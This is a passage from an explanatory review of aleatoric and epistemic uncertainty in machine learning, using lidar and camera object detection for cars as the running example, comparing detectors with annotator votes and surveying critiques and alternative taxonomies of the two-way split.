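In a simplified one-dimensional example, a car's rear faces the lidar and each point has an error with a standard deviation of 10 cm. With 100 points on the rear, its position is uncertain by about 1 cm; with four points, by about 5 cm. No points fall on the front, so its position has to be estimated from what is known about car lengths. If those vary by 40 cm, the front is uncertain by about 40 cm, however many points fall on the rear. Feng and colleagues report that their estimates reflect distance, the number of points and the L-shape that a car's two visible sides form in a scan. Using the estimates to train a detector improved its accuracy.

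The method assumes that annotators identify the class correctly, that they select the right points with few exceptions, and that their boxes are unbiased. Because of the last assumption, it centres the distribution on the human box and calculates only the spread. If annotators gave every half-visible car a standard length 30 cm too short, the distribution would be centred on the wrong length. Those annotators would also agree with each other, even though the lidar points don't determine the length. The inferred spread therefore measures ambiguity in the scan, which can differ greatly from disagreement between annotators.

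### Comparing detectors with annotators

Penquitt and colleagues compared the class probabilities of six detectors, including YOLOv8, RT-DETR and Faster R-CNN, with the human votes. Most of these detectors do not output probabilities that sum to one, so the team recalibrated the scores, added a probability for "background" and rescaled the result. They then measured the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which is the amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other. If a detector gives 0.9 for "car" and 0.1 for "van" and the votes split 0.6 to 0.4, the distance is 0.3.

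For detections that matched a real object in COCO, the average total variation distance from the human votes ranged from 0.25 for Faster R-CNN to 0.75 for OWL-ViT, a detector that finds objects from text descriptions. The Jensen–Shannon distance from the votes ranged from 0.26 to 0.63, compared with about 0.1 between groups of people who labelled the same objects with and without a suggestion. More accurate detectors were not closer to the votes, with a correlation of −0.02 between average precision and total variation distance. Training on the votes instead of single labels helped only slightly.

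These distances measure more than ambiguity. If every annotator calls an object a car and the detector gives 0.6 for "car" and 0.4 for "background", the distance is 0.4, even though the detector has not confused the car with any other class. The recalibration may have made this worse, because it counted correct detections of objects missing from the original annotations as mistakes. The ranking of detectors also changed between datasets, with Faster R-CNN closest to the votes on COCO but furthest from them on Pascal VOC, at a distance of 0.71.

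The class probabilities also represent total uncertainty, so the comparison cannot show whether a separate aleatoric estimate would match the votes better. A direct test would apply the entropy decomposition to an ensemble of detectors and check whether the aleatoric part ranks objects in the same order as the votes do. Penquitt and colleagues did not run this test, although the votes it needs now exist.

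There is less evidence for bounding boxes. Kraus and Dietmayer, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, and Beemelmanns and colleagues evaluated their variance heads on datasets with one annotated box per object. Their results can show that the predicted variance is higher for occluded objects or matches the typical error, but not that it is high where annotators would draw different boxes. No direct comparison of a detector's aleatoric estimate with repeated human boxes has turned up, so it is still unknown whether the two match.

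## Arguments against a two-way split

Some critics object to the two categories themselves. They argue that whether uncertainty is labelled aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the modeller plans to do, and that published definitions contradict each other. Even if a detector's aleatoric estimate exactly matched the spread of bounding boxes that people repeatedly drew around the same object, researchers could still disagree about whether that spread is aleatoric.

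### When a hidden pedestrian counts as epistemic

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, define the two kinds of uncertainty for engineers who analyse risk. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' word for aleatoric) if the modeller sees none.

Suppose a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs. No network can locate the feet from that one frame, so an engineer designing an emergency brake, which has to act at once, would call the uncertainty aleatoric. A colleague designing the route planner would call the same uncertainty epistemic, because the car can get more information by waiting, moving half a metre to the side or consulting a second sensor.

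The usual reply is to hold the input fixed. Gillis and Trappenberg, for example, call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible only relative to a given observation model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show why this is necessary. Two classes that overlap on one feature may separate completely once a second feature is added, which removes the aleatoric uncertainty. They point out that the new feature changes the learning problem, so the uncertainty was still irreducible in the original problem.

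This reply is harder to apply when the input keeps growing. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, discusses a chatbot that can ask follow-up questions. The set of possible inputs, all texts up to some length, stays the same throughout the conversation. The same is true of a network that accepts video of any length. If the first ten frames don't reveal the feet but an eleventh is coming, either label is defensible, and the choice depends on whether the system will wait for that frame.

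Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, express the same dependence as a formula. Let x be the input, y the answer and z something relevant that the input leaves out, such as a later frame or a radar reading. Then

variance of y given x = average variance of y given x and z + average squared bias

where the bias is the error in the average prediction that comes from not knowing z. Suppose the lower edge of a half-hidden pedestrian's box has a variance of 36 squared pixels given one frame. Half of the people who look like this are adults, whose feet lie 5 pixels below the average position, and half are children, whose feet lie 5 pixels above it. Within each group the variance is 11. The total is 11 + 25 = 36, and a sensor that could tell adults from children would remove 25 of it. To a network that has only the one frame, all 36 are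 noise.

Leaving out z can also make the aleatoric uncertainty too low for some objects. Suppose instead that the two groups have the same average position but variances of 12 and 60. A network that cannot tell them apart would correctly learn the average variance, 36, and would then be overconfident about every member of the second group. Gruber and colleagues note that this can happen even if z does not help to predict y at all. Their example is the annotator's identity, since some annotators are more reliable than others.

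The dependence on the model may have a limit. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) accept that a die roll is random only to someone who ignores how the die was thrown. But they argue that radioactive decay is random by physical law, and that no richer model would make it predictable. The nearest equivalent in a camera is the random arrival of photons. Even with this randomness, a longer exposure of a still scene reduces uncertainty about its brightness, because a pixel's photon count varies by about 10% when it collects 100 photons on average and by about 1% when it collects 10,000.

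### Only two answers left

Kirchhof and colleagues collected four definitions of epistemic uncertainty and two of aleatoric uncertainty from the literature. Their table also includes three approaches that treat the labels as a matter of convention or organise uncertainty differently.

They show the conflict with a small example. A network has learned that a certain kind of roadside shape is either always a pedestrian or never one, and it considers both equally likely. The probability θ of the label "pedestrian" is therefore either 1 or 0. How much epistemic uncertainty is left depends on the definition:

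- If it is disagreement between the remaining models, it is at its maximum, because the two could not disagree more. Mutual information gives 1 bit.
- If it is the number of models that still fit the data, it is close to zero, because only two remain out of infinitely many.
- If it is distance from the training data, the example does not determine it. The answer depends on how many similar shapes the network has met.

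The rules that Wimmer and colleagues proposed for uncertainty measures do not clearly support the second, near-zero answer, although Kirchhof and colleagues attribute it to those rules. Under one rule, the epistemic estimate rises when a belief spreads out around the same average, and no belief with an average of 0.5 is more spread out than this one. It should therefore score at least as high as a belief in which every θ is equally likely, which another rule places at the maximum. The near-zero answer follows from counting models, whatever rules one adds.

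The definitions suit different purposes. Someone deciding which shapes to label next should prefer disagreement, because a single label would settle this case. If every value of θ were equally likely, one label would reveal much less. Someone who wants to know how far training has narrowed the possibilities should count models. Someone worried about an unfamiliar object should measure distance. Problems arise when a paper justifies its estimate by one definition and tests it by another.

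### Whether model bias is reducible

A similar conflict affects aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a trained camera network estimates the distance to pedestrians with an average squared error of 10 square metres. With unlimited data, this type of network could at best reach 9, while the best possible predictor using the same images would reach 4. The difference of 5 between these two limits is model bias.

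| What counts as aleatoric | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the best possible predictor | 4 | 6 |
| Error of the best predictor of the chosen type | 9 | 1 |

Hüllermeier and Waegeman class the bias from a poorly chosen type of model as epistemic, because choosing a better type would reduce it. Others reply that no amount of data would remove this bias. Some of them require all epistemic uncertainty to vanish as the dataset grows without limit, and under that requirement the bias has to count as aleatoric.

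Neither version tells an engineer what to do. On the first, the 6 looks like a good reason to collect data, but data would remove only 1 of it. On the second, the 9 looks like a reason to buy a better camera, although a better network would remove 5. Bias has its own remedy, so whichever category it joins, that category mixes two remedies. (The variance head follows the second view without anyone choosing it, since it learns bias as noise.)

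Some researchers set the problem aside because a large neural network can represent almost any function. Gruber and colleagues object that this reasoning assumes the data contain every relevant feature, measured without error.

### Noise inside the epistemic part

The two parts also interact when no bias exists. Gruber and colleagues use the simplest case available, a straight line fitted to points that really do lie along a line, with random noise of standard deviation σ. The width of the interval for a new prediction is proportional to

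σ √(1 + h)

where h depends on how many training points there are and how close they lie to the new input. More data make h smaller. Gruber and colleagues conclude that nobody can split total uncertainty into a sum of aleatoric and estimation uncertainty, even here.

The variances of the noise and the fitted line add up to the total variance, σ² + σ²h, but their standard deviations don't add up to the interval's width. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 cm and the fitted line has one of 3 cm, the total is 5 cm, because 16 + 9 = 25. A more serious difficulty is that σ² appears in both terms. Doubling the noise's standard deviation also doubles the line's, from 3 to 6 cm, even though the training inputs have not changed. Haußmann and colleagues likewise note that observation noise affects the size of the epistemic part.

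This complicates the tests of entanglement. An epistemic estimate is supposed to stay constant when only the noise changes, but for this line the correct epistemic variance grows with the noise. Mutual information would stay constant, because with normally distributed noise of known size it is ½ log₂(1 + h), or 0.32 bits in this example, whatever the value of σ. So whether a perfect estimate passes the test can depend on whether it is measured as variance or as mutual information. The effect is probably small for a detector with a large training set, because h is small, but it could matter for rare objects.

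### Starting from a decision

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues propose a replacement for the two categories. They start with a set of possible actions and a loss function that measures how bad each action would be in each state of the world. The uncertainty of a belief is the expected loss of the best action under that belief. If the action is to name a single number and the loss is squared error, this uncertainty is the variance. If the action is to state a probability distribution and the loss is logarithmic, it is the entropy. The task therefore determines whether to use variance or entropy, a choice that often looks arbitrary.

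Other loss functions give other measures of uncertainty. Suppose a car must either brake or drive on, and the loss is 100 for hitting a pedestrian and 1 for braking when no one is there. If the probability that someone is there is p, driving on has an expected loss of 100p and braking has an expected loss of 1 − p. The uncertainty is the smaller of the two.

| Probability of a pedestrian | Entropy (bits) | Expected loss of the best action |
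|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Entropy is highest at a probability of 0.5, where the car should clearly brake, but the expected loss is highest near 0.01, where braking and not braking are about equally good. Perfect information would remove all the expected loss, so a second look is worth about twice as much at 0.01 as at 0.5.

The same account defines "reducible" uncertainty as the total uncertainty minus the uncertainty expected to remain after unlimited new data. That quantity depends on the loss, the learning method and the policy for collecting data. For example, if a fleet records only in summer, unlimited recordings may not reduce uncertainty about snow-covered signs. The formula also allows new data other than labelled training images. For the hidden pedestrian, one can compare the expected reduction from waiting for another frame with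 that from labelling more images, without deciding which to call "epistemic".

Bickford Smith and colleagues also list the quantities that researchers have merged under the two words. "Aleatoric" can refer to any of these:

- the entropy that would remain in the model's predictions after unlimited data
- the entropy of the process that generated the training data
- the entropy of the data used to evaluate the model
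- the average entropy of the individual predictions, as in the usual decomposition

"Epistemic" uncertainty can mean the fall in predictive entropy that unlimited data would bring, the entropy of the network's weights, or the mutual information between the weights and the prediction. These quantities can differ. For example, uncertainty about the weights doesn't always make the predictions uncertain, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but leaves every output the same. The amount of label noise can also differ between training and test images if a careful team labels the training images and a hurried team labels the test images.

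On this account, mutual information is only an estimate of the reducible uncertainty, and sometimes a poor one. In the earlier example of exact inference, ten "pedestrian" labels left 0.41 bits of total uncertainty but only 0.05 bits of mutual information. If such objects are always pedestrians, more labels will eventually remove all 0.41 bits, about eight times the estimate. Bickford Smith and colleagues ran similar tests with simple models that allow exact inference and would converge on the truth with unlimited data. The estimates could be far off when data were scarce, because a model with few examples simulates its own future data badly, but they improved as the dataset grew.

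Mutual information works well in active learning. In their experiments, it chose better examples to label than total entropy did, even where total entropy more accurately estimated the long-run reduction in uncertainty. They suggest that it succeeds because it approximates how much the next label would reveal about the weights. Active learning adds a few labels at a time, so this short-run gain matters more than the long-run reduction. They do not claim that this holds in every setting, but success in choosing labels is therefore weak evidence that an estimate measures reducible uncertainty.

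### Recording a source or a task

A different response is to use more categories. Gruber and colleagues organise uncertainty by source, including missing variables, measurement errors, wrong labels, missing data and changes between training and use. Haußmann and colleagues keep the word "epistemic" but divide it into four parts:

- **Training variability** is how far a trained network lies from the best fit to its own dataset, because of random starting weights or imperfect optimisation.
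- **Data variability** is how far that best fit lies from the one that unlimited data would give.
- **Model bias** is how far the best network of the chosen type lies from the truth.
- **Domain shift** is the difference between the conditions in which the network trained and those in which it works.

Uncertainty about a model's parameters can be separated from uncertainty about a future observation. For example, more observations shrink the error bar on an average photon count but don't make the next count any less random.

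Kirchhof and colleagues favour organising uncertainty by source or by task. In a task-based scheme, an engineer specifies what the uncertainty estimate is for and how to score it, then looks for the estimator that scores best. Kirchhof and colleagues describe one system that abstains from a prediction if the input lies too far from the training data or if the class probabilities are too uncertain. It uses two estimators, neither of which needs to be labelled aleatoric or epistemic.

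None of these authors works through fog, a hidden pedestrian and an unknown vehicle, but their schemes would record roughly the following.

| Case | By source | Physics taxonomy | By task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Degraded measurements, no radar input, fog missing from the training data | Domain shift or too little data, plus aleatoric noise from lost contrast | Which objects will the detector miss at this distance? |
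| Hidden pedestrian | A missing variable (the view behind the car), inconsistent annotators | Aleatoric for a single frame, plus bias if the network learned a wrong rule about hidden bodies | How much would another frame reduce the risk? |
| Unknown vehicle | Objects missing from the training data | Domain shift | Should the car slow down, and should someone label this image? |

The two-way split would label the fog as both, the pedestrian as aleatoric and the vehicle as epistemic. For fog, the finer schemes are clearly more useful, because recording foggy images and adding radar are different remedies. They add less for the unknown vehicle, where "domain shift" mostly restates the problem. The measure that Haußmann and colleagues propose for domain shift does not quite fit this case either, because it compares the correct answers for the same input in the old and new conditions, and the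 change here is in how often the input occurs. An image of an overturned trailer has the same correct label in both conditions, so the measure is zero, or undefined if such images never occurred in the old conditions.

### What anyone can measure

Finer categories of uncertainty would be of limited use if nobody could quantify them. Haußmann and colleagues say that their own categories are "not strictly separable in practice", that domain shift is typically unobservable, and that whether an uncertainty estimate rises under shift depends on the method.

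During development, engineers can measure several of the parts as averages over a dataset. Retraining on the same data with different random seeds, as a deep ensemble does, shows the training variability. Data variability takes more work to measure. Jiménez and colleagues argue that separating it from training variability requires sampling repeatedly from the source of the data, or from a simulation of it. The spread of a model's predictions cannot reveal its bias. Repeated human labels can help, but the pair method of Johnson and colleagues does not separate bias from variance. Engineers can more easily find the contribution of a missing sensor by training one network with radar and one without, then comparing their errors.

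These are averages, but a car needs an estimate for each frame. For a single frame, the finer parts are no easier to estimate than the original two, and probably harder, because more quantities have to be estimated from the same few predictions. Bickford Smith and colleagues face the same difficulty, because their method usually has to forecast the benefit of new data using data simulated by the model itself. If a network assigned all its probability for an overturned trailer to "building", it would simulate only that label, and the method would forecast no benefit from obtaining the true one.

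However, some sources of uncertainty can be observed directly. A lidar beam that stops at a parked car shows that the space behind the car is unseen, and a visibility sensor can detect fog. A system can use these signals to identify a cause without decomposing the uncertainty, but not to determine how large the resulting error will be.

The task-based scheme has the best claim to improve estimation, because engineers can check the outcomes of many tasks, such as how often a detector missed an object or how accurate it was on the images it accepted. Nobody can check an aleatoric estimate for a single image in the same way. But a score chosen for one task may fail on a slightly different one. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that in the ImageNet benchmark, the best method for detecting wrong answers differed from the best method for abstaining from them, though the two tasks are closely related.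 The Mahalanobis score, tuned on mild corruption, was no longer the best when the corruption got worse.

Jiménez and colleagues want a finer taxonomy, mainly so that papers state which components an estimate covers. For safety-critical systems, they recommend checking bias separately on held-out data and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds, because those estimates leave out bias and part of the variance.

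### Why many critics would keep the words

Hüllermeier and Waegeman defend the distinction with an example. Someone who has no idea whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail is as uncertain as someone waiting for a coin to land, but a dictionary would help only the first person. They concede that the difference may not matter to an agent that has to decide immediately. It matters to an agent that can postpone the decision or look for information, such as a robot that can choose between asking a human and taking a new picture.

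Some evidence suggests that distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty can be useful in practice. Gruber and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which Nguyen and colleagues compared ways of choosing examples to label. Choosing examples with high epistemic uncertainty worked better than choosing at random or by entropy, and adding examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help.

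Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen give engineers a further reason to keep aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty apart, which is that a shared lack of knowledge can make separate events depend on each other. Because of this dependence, the choice of label would often affect a decision. Some safety analysts hold that an ambiguous label is unimportant when it would not, a view that PNNL, a US national laboratory, set out to test on a safety study. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in any one frame. If the misses come from fresh noise in every frame, it misses the same person three times running in 0.1% of cases. If it instead always misses one kind of pedestrian, who makes up 10% of the total, it does so in 10% of cases, and a safety case that assumes independent noise would underestimate the rate of three misses in a row by a factor of 100. However, a parked car can also hide the same person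 in all three frames, even if occlusion is labelled aleatoric, so an analyst has to check whether the cause of a miss persists as well as how it is labelled.

Li, in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, maintains that the two kinds of uncertainty have different sources and fundamentally different meanings, but acknowledges that they often occur together. Engineers learn the statistics of wind loads from past records, so their model of the random wind is uncertain and improves with data. The same is true of a variance head, which is also a model of noise learned from a limited sample.

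The critics disagree about whether to keep the terms. Bickford Smith and colleagues want to replace the two-way view with their decision-based account. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep both words as a rough way to communicate what an estimate is for, provided that authors define exactly what they mean. The second proposal would require less change from the field and would remove most of the conflicts described here. For the hidden pedestrian, one paper could report "the expected fall in box-edge error from labelling 10,000 more frames, with one frame as input and this network", and another could report the expected fall from waiting half a second. Readers would not confuse the two results even if both papers called them epistemic.
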